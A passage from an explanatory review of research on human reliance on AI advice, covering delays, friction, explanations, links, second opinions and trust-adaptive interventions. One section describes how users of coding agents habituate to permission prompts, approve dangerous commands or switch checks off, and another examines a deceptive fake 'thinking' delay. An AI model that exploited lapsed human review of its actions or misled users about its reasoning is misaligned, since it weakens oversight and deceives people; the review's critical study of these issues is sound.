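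Slower answers did not get detectably more votes. But when the wait doubled, visitors became about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from an average of 23.1%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The researchers found the same discouraging effect in 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use. Some of the unasked questions may have been meant to check an answer, in which case a long delay could leave people relying on a wrong answer they would otherwise have challenged.

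The way an answer appeared on the screen affected votes much more than the wait did. Visitors normally watched the text appear bit by bit, but the website sometimes showed a stored answer almost instantly. The same texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant versions superficial or incorrect more often, so changing how fast the text appears can change what people think of its content.

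### An extra click that came with a message

An extra click takes almost no time, but it can still discourage people from asking for advice. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 100 people in the United States answer 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects. The first 20 measured what people knew. On the other 40, they could press a button to see an answer from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The researchers made its answers worse in foreign policy and computer science so that its accuracy would vary between subjects.

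One group sometimes met a second button. It appeared in subjects where the participant had beaten the AI's average score in the quiz. A message asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction and told them how many questions out of ten the AI usually got right and how many they could expect to get right themselves. (The paper's formula states the comparison the other way round, but the text and the screenshot support this version.)

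The group with the extra click looked at the AI's answers significantly less often than the control group in all four subjects. Each pair of figures in the table lists the control group first.

| | Foreign policy | Mathematics | Computer science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy (approximate) | 30% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Participants' accuracy | 40%, 46% | 67%, 66% | 55%, 58% | 67%, 67% |
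| Their estimate of the AI's accuracy | 53%, 45% | 63%, 57% | 58%, 53% | 60%, 55% |
| Their estimate of their own accuracy without AI | 35%, 47% | 47%, 58% | 25%, 36% | 40%, 48% |

No one had outscored the AI in biology, so the second button never appeared there, but people still asked for the AI's answers less often. This is an example of spillover, a change in behaviour on tasks where the designer did not apply the intervention.

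The second click added effort, but the message also gave people information, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Someone who learns that she is better than the AI at mathematics has a good reason not to ask it, even if asking is easy. One participant gave "Being told the AI would mostly get it wrong" as a reason for not clicking. To find out how much the click itself mattered, researchers would need to test the click and the message separately, in different groups.

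The information could also explain the spillover. In every subject, people who had the extra click thought less of the AI and more of themselves than the control group did, although most of these differences are small compared with their margins of error. In mathematics and foreign policy, a lower opinion of the AI was closer to the truth. In biology the control group already underestimated it badly, and the group with the extra click underestimated it slightly more. (Effort could have spilled over too, if people who kept meeting a second button got out of the habit of pressing the first.)

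It isn't clear whether anyone lost useful help. Someone who accepted every AI answer in biology would have been right about 90% of the time, so help was available. But Collins and colleagues did not record what people would have answered alone, and they acknowledge they can't tell who needed the AI's answer. Some participants clicked out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had, and they could give up those clicks without losing anything. Accuracy in biology was the same in both groups, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a loss of around ten percentage points.

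Spillover like this could last, because people who stop asking the AI also stop learning how good it is. After each of the 40 questions, participants found out whether they were right, but they found out whether the AI was right only if they had looked at its answer.

### Frustration, reactance, workarounds and habituation

People also react to the obstacle itself, whatever they think of the AI. If the invoice program makes the clerk type a reason in a box each time she accepts the AI's verdict, she may get frustrated because the box keeps her from finishing her work. She may resent a program telling her how to do her job, which is called reactance. She may find a workaround and type "ok" every time. Or after a month she may fill in the box without thinking, which is called habituation.

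Frustration should ease if the box takes less work, and reactance should ease if the user can switch it off, even if she never does. Workarounds can arise without any bad feeling, and a designer can often find them in the program's logs. Habituation develops with repetition, so a short experiment can easily miss it.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, saw several of these reactions in one study. They had 24 people write short paragraphs with GPT-4o, using an ordinary chatbot and six versions with added friction:

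- People had to write a prompt of at least 20 words, and the reply was about half as long as the prompt.
- People wrote a tentative response of their own before the AI replied.
- The reply was readable only while people held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together.
- People moved a slider to see the reply, which disappeared again after 15 seconds.
- The AI wrote only one sentence at a time.
- The AI replied only with questions.

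All six versions increased workload, frustration and writing time. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and the 20-word minimum more than doubled that. All six also took longer on average than writing without AI. Users who notice this have a sensible reason to abandon the tool. One participant said of the disappearing text, "I just wrote it myself."

People felt that the writing was more their own in all six versions, and they remembered more of it in most. A designer who wants students to learn from writing might accept the extra time for these benefits. But Chen and Gero did not measure whether anyone accepted wrong advice, so designers who want people to catch the AI's errors can't conclude much from the results.

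Some people complied with the rules without doing the extra thinking. One participant reached the 20-word minimum by adding long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the AI's earlier text into new prompts. Others put more thought into adapting, such as by asking a series of smaller questions when the AI could write only one sentence at a time. The versions that hid the reply also distracted from the writing, and one participant described being busy with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info".

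The order of the versions varied between participants, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the differences. But each person used each version only once, for a few minutes, which is long enough to reveal annoyance and some workarounds but not what happens after weeks of use.

A smaller study suggests that the people who rely most on AI may be the least willing to put up with friction. In *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026), six designers used GPT-4o to develop product ideas. The tool first showed complete answers, then hid every second word, then revealed the words slowly, and finally described its ideas in cryptic metaphors. One designer copied the complete answers word for word and rejected all three kinds of friction, saying, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on."

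Kocaballi and colleagues suggest reactance as an explanation, since a person who values efficiency may see friction as a threat to it. The designer's remark could equally reflect ordinary frustration at losing time, and the study could not distinguish the two. Because the new claim about heavy users rests on one person, the remark also adds little to Buçinca and colleagues' finding that people who liked an interface more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

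Other designers made good use of the slow text. One came up with ideas while waiting, then returned to the AI's answer to adjust them. These designers had an open-ended problem and wanted to contribute to it, which may be why the delay gave them time to think but did little for most of Tan and colleagues' participants.

All six designers met the four versions in the same order, so the researchers can't separate the effect of each version from practice or fatigue. One designer gave up on the metaphors, for example, but might have coped with them better at the start of the session.

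### Permission prompts in everyday use

The best evidence on habituation comes from tools that people use for hours at a time, such as AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of these agents ask for permission before they act. Each request adds friction, and overreliance here means approving a harmful command.

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suggests that reviewing them can become a habit, but also says that most of the commands are probably safe and routine, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

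According to a summary on the website Hyrax, people in Anthropic's tests stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like habituation, although fatigue or growing trust could also cause it. However, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, before they had seen many prompts. Some may have brought the habit from earlier work, and others may have been unable to recognise the danger, in which case a pause would not help them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains.

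The summary omits how many safe commands the same people blocked, so readers can't tell whether they got worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones or approved more commands of both kinds. Anthropic was also using these results to argue for replacing the user's checks with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people expect to revise a plan, whereas most individual commands need no changes. The two rejection rates would therefore differ even if people read both with equal care.

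Interviews and surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. Older security research, as summarised in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), similarly found that people accept consent requests out of habit when the requests look like familiar boilerplate.

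Designers add permission prompts to make people check each action, but many users stop the prompts from appearing, and some then check no actions at all. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that turns off every permission request. The company calls this setting unsafe in most situations.

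This workaround can have serious consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often people who use automatic approval run into problems.

Users can approve fewer steps by hand without paying less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a February 2026 report on another Anthropic study, says experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Some of them may be supervising it more selectively, watching for signs of trouble instead of answering every prompt.

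## Adding explanations, warnings and second opinions

Delays and questions leave users to find the AI's errors using what they already know, while explanations, warnings and second opinions give them more information. That information can improve their judgment only if it differs between right and wrong advice. Otherwise, it mostly raises or lowers their overall trust in the AI.

### What makes a cue informative

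Suppose a phone app names wild mushrooms and is right 80% of the time, so the odds that any one answer is right are 4 to 1. A cue, such as a warning, changes those odds as follows:

odds after the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue / share of wrong answers with the cue)

If the app puts "This may be wrong" under every answer, the warning is equally common under right and wrong answers, so the odds that an answer with the warning is right stay at 4 to 1. If the warning appears under 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, those odds fall by a factor of six. An answer with the warning is right only 40% of the time, and an answer without it is right 90% of the time.

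A warning on every answer can still change what people do. Someone who thought the app was nearly infallible may become more cautious, which raises her acceptance threshold (c). That helps if she was trusting the app too much. She may also start comparing each mushroom with a field guide, where what she finds will differ between right and wrong answers. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer may have worked this way, if its apparent benefit wasn't due to chance. But the warning helps only while people keep checking, and they tend to stop noticing a message they see every day.

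If an AI explains every answer, the presence of an explanation doesn't help users tell whether the answer is right. Its content might help, if explanations of wrong answers have gaps or contradictions that users can spot. Users who can't judge the content may take the explanation as a sign of competence, as Buçinca and colleagues argued, and accept more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect.

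### Explanations, links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources separately. In August 2024, 308 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with GPT-4o and made half of them wrong. Some answers came alone, and others with a paragraph of explanation, three web links, or both.

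The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The d′ and c values are calculated from those rates.

| | Theta right | Theta wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | −0.79 |

(The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.)

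Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The evidence is stronger for right answers, where agreement rose by 11 points (p = .002). Agreement with wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, which is only about one and a half standard errors, and they did not test this rise on its own. The calculated threshold for accepting an answer (c) fell by about three standard errors, while the calculated ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose by about one. This suggests that explanations mainly lowered the threshold.

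People also thought Theta justified its wrong answers about as well as its right ones. When an answer came with an explanation and no links, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65% to 28%, with a similar fall for right answers. Users may therefore miss an error they would have caught by asking another question, because the first reply looked complete.

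Links did better, raising agreement with right answers by six points and lowering agreement with wrong answers by ten. The difference between these effects was significant (p = .002). Right and wrong answers had equal numbers of links, so the useful information was in the pages. Kim and colleagues found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which means a wrong answer often came with evidence against it. In a real product, an AI may take a wrong answer from an unreliable page and link to that page, and checking the link would then make the error more convincing.

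Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw links and did not click. People chose whether to click, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference. Links also raised people's confidence in their answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used the real ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. They accepted 9 of the 13 wrong answers it gave in its first reply. Across both rounds of questions, people reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources.

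Contradictions in an explanation can also expose an error. Theta's answer to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't (p = .002).

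The contradictions arose by accident, on only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. Even when shown a contradiction, seven in ten people still accepted the answer.

The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. People rejected wrong answers best with links alone and accepted right answers best with links and an explanation. If they behaved the same way with a better AI, links alone would lead to more right answers than links with an explanation only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. Theta was right 50% of the time, so the experiment favoured links alone more than a test with a modern system would.

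### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Many recent models write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared these traces with other kinds of explanation. The researchers gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four of which were right.

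Each group had 25 people. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. As before, d′ and c are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
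| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this contrast. People who saw the trace accepted right answers 15 points more often and wrong answers no more often, and their d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, was about the same as that of the two-sided group.

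The two-sided explanation left people's threshold for accepting where it was without any explanation, while the trace and the one-sided argument both made people more accepting. A designer mainly worried about overreliance might choose the two-sided explanation for that reason. But each d′ has a standard error of very roughly 0.2, and the main text reports no significance tests, so the experiment can't show that any of these formats is better than the others.

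People, however, preferred the one-sided argument. They were most likely to say it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a separate model had written the argument afterwards.

People can overlook useful cues in an AI's explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question in the explanations predicted whether the AI was right, but that people relied on surface features such as quotations.

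### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations sometimes improve judgment a great deal. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten LSAT reasoning questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six of which were right. Students who saw only the answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones. When ChatGPT-5 was wrong, they found the right answer 27.5% of the time. With ChatGPT-5's explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the 60% the students would have scored by accepting every answer.

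An LSAT explanation is an argument about a short text, so a reader can compare each step with the text. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, the explanation may have made the AI's answer easy to check. Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people have to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes. Students given explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 16.2% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong. This was the lowest rate of any group, though the groups did not differ significantly.

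In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left it almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made them significantly more confident.

The LSAT result needs repeating with more people and questions. Each group had 20 students, and all the evidence on wrong advice comes from four questions. The paper also reports the same test statistics for accuracy and for error recovery, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

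The two tasks also show when a confidence score is useful. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to its answer even when it was wrong, so the probabilities did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Students who saw them were right 47.0% of the time, slightly less often than those who saw only the answers. On the visual puzzles, the model spread its probabilities more widely. Students who saw them recovered from 37.5% of its errors, the highest rate of any group, though the difference was again not significant.

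*From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted incomes and criminal reoffending with help from an AI model. Adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

### A second opinion on every case

Lu and colleagues tested whether a second opinion could help people catch an AI's mistakes. In their first experiment, 428 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The workers saw recommendations from a version of the language model RoBERTa that the researchers had trained for the task. The AI was right on 15 of the reviews.

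A control group saw only the AI's recommendation, while the other participants also saw another worker's judgment on every review. The researchers had asked 34 workers to classify the reviews without AI. They used the judgments of the three who agreed with the AI most often (77% of the time on average), three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least often (30%).

Overreliance fell and underreliance rose in all three groups with second opinions. The table shows each change from the control group as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages in standard deviations. All six changes were significant (p < .001).

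| Second opinions from | Fall in overreliance | Rise in underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| High-agreement workers | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Medium-agreement workers | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Low-agreement workers | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The second opinions reduced overreliance more than they increased underreliance, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. In the high-agreement group, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about six. Weighted by how often each error was possible, these changes lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. By the same calculation, the high-agreement opinions would have raised accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about 66% of the time. No group differed significantly from the control in appropriate reliance, which Lu and colleagues define as the share of correct decisions.

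### Why disagreement did not improve judgment

Lu and colleagues fitted a regression to see how people responded when the second worker agreed or disagreed with the AI on a particular review. The table shows the chance, calculated from the regression's coefficients, that a typical person would accept the AI's recommendation on a typical review.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
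| High-agreement worker agreed | 83% | 71% |
| High-agreement worker disagreed | 67% | 55% |
| Medium-agreement worker agreed | 84% | 64% |
| Medium-agreement worker disagreed | 72% | 59% |
| Low-agreement worker agreed | 83% | 66% |
| Low-agreement worker disagreed | 73% | 49% |

Disagreement significantly reduced acceptance in all six comparisons with the control group (p < .001). It cut the odds of accepting correct advice by roughly 60% to 70% and wrong advice by roughly 60% to 75%. People therefore treated disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI whether or not the AI was wrong.

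How much doubt was reasonable depends on how often the second workers were right when they disagreed. The figures below are calculated from how often they agreed with right and wrong recommendations.

| Second opinions from | Their own accuracy | Chance that the AI was wrong when they disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| High-agreement workers | 72% | 43% |
| Medium-agreement workers | 52% | 27% |
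| Low-agreement workers | 42% | 26% |

The AI was wrong on 25% of the reviews. Disagreement from a medium- or low-agreement worker hardly changed that chance. Disagreement from a high-agreement worker raised it more, but the AI was still more likely to be right than wrong, so someone with no view of their own should have followed it every time.

People could not know this, because the interface did not show how accurate the second workers were. When the AI was right, disagreement from low-agreement workers reduced acceptance nearly as much as disagreement from high-agreement workers. A designer could show each adviser's track record, or the reasons for the second opinion, which Lu and colleagues recommend.

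Even when the second worker repeated the AI's mistake, people were significantly less likely to accept it than if they had seen no second opinion. When the second worker agreed with a correct recommendation, acceptance fell slightly but not significantly. Earlier disagreements may have made people doubt the AI, or the second opinion may have made them look at the review more carefully. The medium- and low-agreement groups did spend longer on each decision than the control group.

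The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, though, and people spent only about five to eight seconds on each, too little time to read them carefully. They knew so little about each review that many probably used disagreement as a shortcut. Lu and colleagues point out that paid data labellers often work this way, but a doctor who has examined a patient would have more to compare with a second opinion.

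The main significance tests also treat each person's 20 decisions as independent, which makes the p-values too small. The regression accounts for differences between people and between reviews, so it is better evidence that disagreement reduced acceptance.

### Does it matter who gives the second opinion?

Their second experiment, with 516 people, used the same reviews and high- and low-agreement opinions. The researchers told some participants that the opinions came from another worker and others that they came from a second AI. Underreliance rose in all four groups with second opinions. Overreliance fell significantly in three of them, but not in the group that saw high-agreement opinions attributed to a second AI.

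That group also made significantly fewer correct decisions than the control group, as did the group that saw low-agreement second opinions from workers. The stated source of these opinions had no significant overall effect on any measure of reliance, so replacing human advisers with another AI would not have avoided the problem.

In the regression, disagreement again reduced acceptance of right advice, but it significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice only for low-agreement opinions. When a supposed second AI that usually disagreed with the first supported the first AI's right answer, people became much less likely to accept that answer. This drop can't be explained if people simply count votes for and against an answer.

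A second opinion can also support the user's own mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* examined teams that had a wrong answer and could have adopted a correct one from an AI. When another AI agreed with the team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%.

Some interfaces show the same model's two best answers instead of a separate opinion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = .006). When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and 61% of people still adopted its suggestion.

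### Second opinions on request

In the first experiment, most of the harm came from unrequested second opinions that disagreed with the AI when it was right, so Lu and colleagues tried letting people decide when to see one. If people ask mainly when the AI looks wrong, they should see fewer misleading objections. In the third experiment, 336 people classified the same reviews. One group had no second opinions, and two groups had a "Request" button that showed the judgment of either a high-agreement or a low-agreement worker.

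Underreliance still rose significantly in both groups that had the button (d = 0.12 and 0.16). Overreliance seemed to fall, but the difference was not significant, and neither was any change in accuracy.

Only 31 people in the high-agreement group and 44 in the low-agreement group pressed the button, a little over a third of each. They were not very good at choosing when to press it. In the high-agreement group, those who used it did so on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. In the low-agreement group, the figures were 43% and 37%. The difference was not significant (p = .086).

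Lu and colleagues then compared each person who had asked for a second opinion at least once with a control participant of similar age, education, programming experience and reasoning test score. Among the 31 who asked for high-agreement opinions, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their matches (p = .009), and underreliance was not significantly higher. Among the 44 who asked for low-agreement opinions, overreliance was lower than for their matches and underreliance was higher, both significantly (p = .003).

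The result for high-agreement opinions is the most hopeful in the paper, but the comparison has a selection problem. The control group had no button, so nobody knows which of its members would have pressed it. People who seek a second opinion may already read more carefully or doubt the AI more, and matching on age and education can't remove such differences. Those who asked had less education and less programming knowledge, on average, than those who never asked.

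The p-value of .009 is also doubtful. The standard deviations reported with it are those of single yes-or-no decisions, which suggests that the test again counted each person's answers as independent. The sample was 31 pairs of people, so the failure to find a rise in underreliance is weak evidence that there was none.

Comparing everyone who had the button with everyone who did not is more reliable, because the researchers assigned those groups at random. In the high-agreement group, underreliance rose overall but not detectably among those who asked for a second opinion. Some of the increase may therefore have come from people who never saw one, perhaps because having the button made them think the AI needed checking. If so, a designer who studied only the people who used the feature would miss one of its side effects.

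### Telling people about an AI's values

Warnings can also describe an AI's values. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, worried that AI suggestions make people's writing more alike and more Western. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, such as a description of a favourite food or an email asking for leave, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue each sentence. Before writing, some participants saw charts of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey on topics such as family, work and religion.

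The researchers measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI. It averaged 36.4% without the charts and 23.8% in the group that saw the charts before answering any questions about their own values (p < .01). Two other groups answered those questions first. Reliance averaged 29.7% in the group that then saw the AI's values alone and 32.2% in the group that saw them next to their own, neither significantly below 36.4%. A test across all four groups was not significant either (p = .127).

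The groups in the one significant comparison also differed in more than the charts. People in the group without charts answered the 15 questions about their own values before they wrote, while people in the successful group answered them afterwards. Reliance may have fallen because of the charts or because people didn't answer the questions first. A fairer comparison is between the group without charts and the group that answered the questions and then saw only the AI's values, and that difference could be due to chance (p = .11).

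Even a clear reduction in reliance would not have shown that people were relying on the AI more appropriately. The suggestions had no right or wrong answers, and the researchers did not measure whether each one suited what the writer wanted to say. The reliance score falls when a writer usefully rejects a sentence that misdescribes her family's holiday, but it also falls when she wastes time retyping a good line in an email to her boss.

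The charts could not help people tell these cases apart, because everyone saw the same charts, which applied to every suggestion. According to the researchers' analysis, most suggestions were unrelated to most of the values shown.

Gao and colleagues wanted people to rely less on AI so that their texts would be more varied, but using less AI text did not reliably have this effect. In the group with the lowest reliance, texts on the same topic were less alike than in the group without charts. The other two groups also relied on AI less on average, but their texts were more alike.

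A better test would ask writers to mark which suggestions matched what they meant, or include some suggestions that contradicted facts the writers had given earlier. The researchers could then count how many good and bad suggestions writers rejected with and without the charts.

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) distinguished between right and wrong advice in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. They showed 61 community health workers in rural India four chatbots that gave the same health advice in different voices. The workers' favorite was the chatbot that told stories about other health workers, but they often trusted it even when it was wrong. They were better at resisting wrong advice from the chatbot they liked least, which spoke formally for the health department.

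The formal voice was the same for right and wrong advice, so the workers could not have used it to tell which advice to reject. Wadhwa and colleagues report that its bureaucratic tone made the workers pause and cross-check the advice.

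## Intervening only in some cases

Warnings, questions and delays can make people reject good advice along with bad. A designer can limit this side effect by adding friction only where overreliance is likely. When a system detects too much distrust, it can also correct underreliance by giving the user reasons to accept the advice.

### How a selective system works

Suppose an AI suggests a tariff code for each parcel at a customs office, and an officer accepts the code or changes it. For every parcel, a selective system goes through a loop:

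1. It estimates how the officer will treat the advice. It might ask how much she trusts the AI, or compare her past accuracy with the AI's on similar parcels.
2. It estimates the chance that the code is wrong, for example from the AI's confidence.
3. It chooses an intervention, such as a pause, an argument against the code, or nothing.
4. It records what she does and, if an inspection later reveals the right code, updates its estimates.

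Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong. Friction makes the officer reject an extra share of wrong advice, a, and an extra share of right advice, b. If rejecting a wrong code always leads to the right one, and rejecting a right code always leads to a mistake, friction improves accuracy when:

p × a > (1 − p) × b

Let a be the average benefit of friction when the advice is wrong, b its average harm when the advice is right, and p the share of advice that is wrong. For friction to help overall, a must be more than nine times b if 10% of the advice is wrong, but only larger than b if half of it is. Adding friction only to doubtful advice raises p among the affected cases. Adding it only for trusting users can raise a, because friction doesn't help users who would have rejected the wrong advice anyway.

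### Adapting to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used only the user's trust to decide when to add friction. For each of 30 questions, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. This rating determined what they saw on the next question.

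In one task, people with a university degree chose between two answers to school science questions. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Each condition had 30 people on the science task and 20 doctors on the diagnosis task. Working alone, the people answering science questions were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 71% of the time. On the science task, they also tested an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time.

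Doctors' trust in the AI predicted how much they relied on it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The table shows what the system added at each extreme. The effects cover only questions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Trust rating | What the system added | Effect compared with no intervention |
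|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | An argument for the AI's answer | Underreliance fell by 13–31%, accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| 9 or 10 | An argument against the AI's answer | Overreliance fell by 10–23%, accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| 0 to 4 | A 10-second message that the AI was thinking, before its answer appeared | No clear gain |
| 9 or 10 | A 10-second pause after the AI's answer appeared | Overreliance fell and accuracy rose |

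Srinivasan and Thomason added the rates of overreliance and underreliance to check that one had not simply replaced the other. The total fell by 9–38% with arguments for the AI's answer and by 19–36% with arguments against it. In at least one setting, the arguments against the AI's answer reduced the total by a larger percentage than they reduced overreliance, so underreliance must have fallen too, which would mean that users got better at telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

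The result at low trust is harder to interpret, because the total of underreliance and overreliance can also fall when users only lower their threshold for accepting advice. Suppose distrustful users go from accepting 16% of right advice and 2% of wrong advice to accepting 50% and 16%. The total falls from 86% to 66%, but d′, which measures how well users tell right advice from wrong, stays at about 1. Lowering the threshold can still be worthwhile if the AI is usually right.

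Arguments shown on every question helped less than arguments shown selectively, and constant arguments for the AI's answer made the doctors less accurate. This supports the case for selective intervention, but the comparisons have some weaknesses:

- People who saw an argument for the AI's answer had to wait 15 seconds before choosing, so the extra time may explain part of the benefit.
- The interventions could change people's trust, so the low-trust cases in one group may have involved different people or questions from those in another.
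- A few people supplied many of the cases. When the researchers averaged results by person, most comparisons at high or low trust had fewer than ten people with enough data.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in a test with 30 people per group. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

A product would need a way to estimate how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring this from the history of answers, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five questions. None had an F1 score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many moments of high or low trust a method found with how many of its detections were correct. Asking users to rate their trust didn't noticeably change behaviour in the study's short sessions, but a question after every decision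 would add friction to daily work. The participants also learned the right answer after each decision, which most users don't.

### Pretending that the AI is thinking

People could do different things during the two 10-second waits. During the pause at high trust, they could compare the AI's answer with the question, and the system asked them to consider it carefully. This fits Rastogi and colleagues' finding that people caught more errors when they had more time to look at a prediction. However, Srinivasan and Thomason tested the waits only on the science task, and their text gives no significance test for the improvement.

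The message shown when trust was low was false, since the AI did no extra reasoning. The researchers hoped it would make distrustful people take the answer more seriously, but it did not improve accuracy or reduce the total of the two errors, so there was no gain to weigh against the deception.

If a similar message did work, it would make wrong answers more persuasive as well as right ones, because it would appear with both, even if the designer only meant to stop users from rejecting good advice. Users couldn't correct for this, because they wouldn't know that the evidence was false. Fake delays would also make honest thinking indicators less informative, since many current models do reason for longer on some questions.

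Such a message doesn't need to be false if it would still work when users knew the truth. Otherwise, the gain depends on a false belief, which is hard to justify in a working product when the designer could be honest about the pause or have the AI actually check its answer.

Srinivasan and Thomason reject manipulating users by "misrepresenting the AI's beliefs" and recommend telling users when a system is modelling their trust. The thinking message is hard to reconcile with this, although strictly it misrepresented what the AI was doing rather than what it believed. Ibrahim and colleagues raise a related concern that typing indicators can contribute to an illusion of human-like behaviour.

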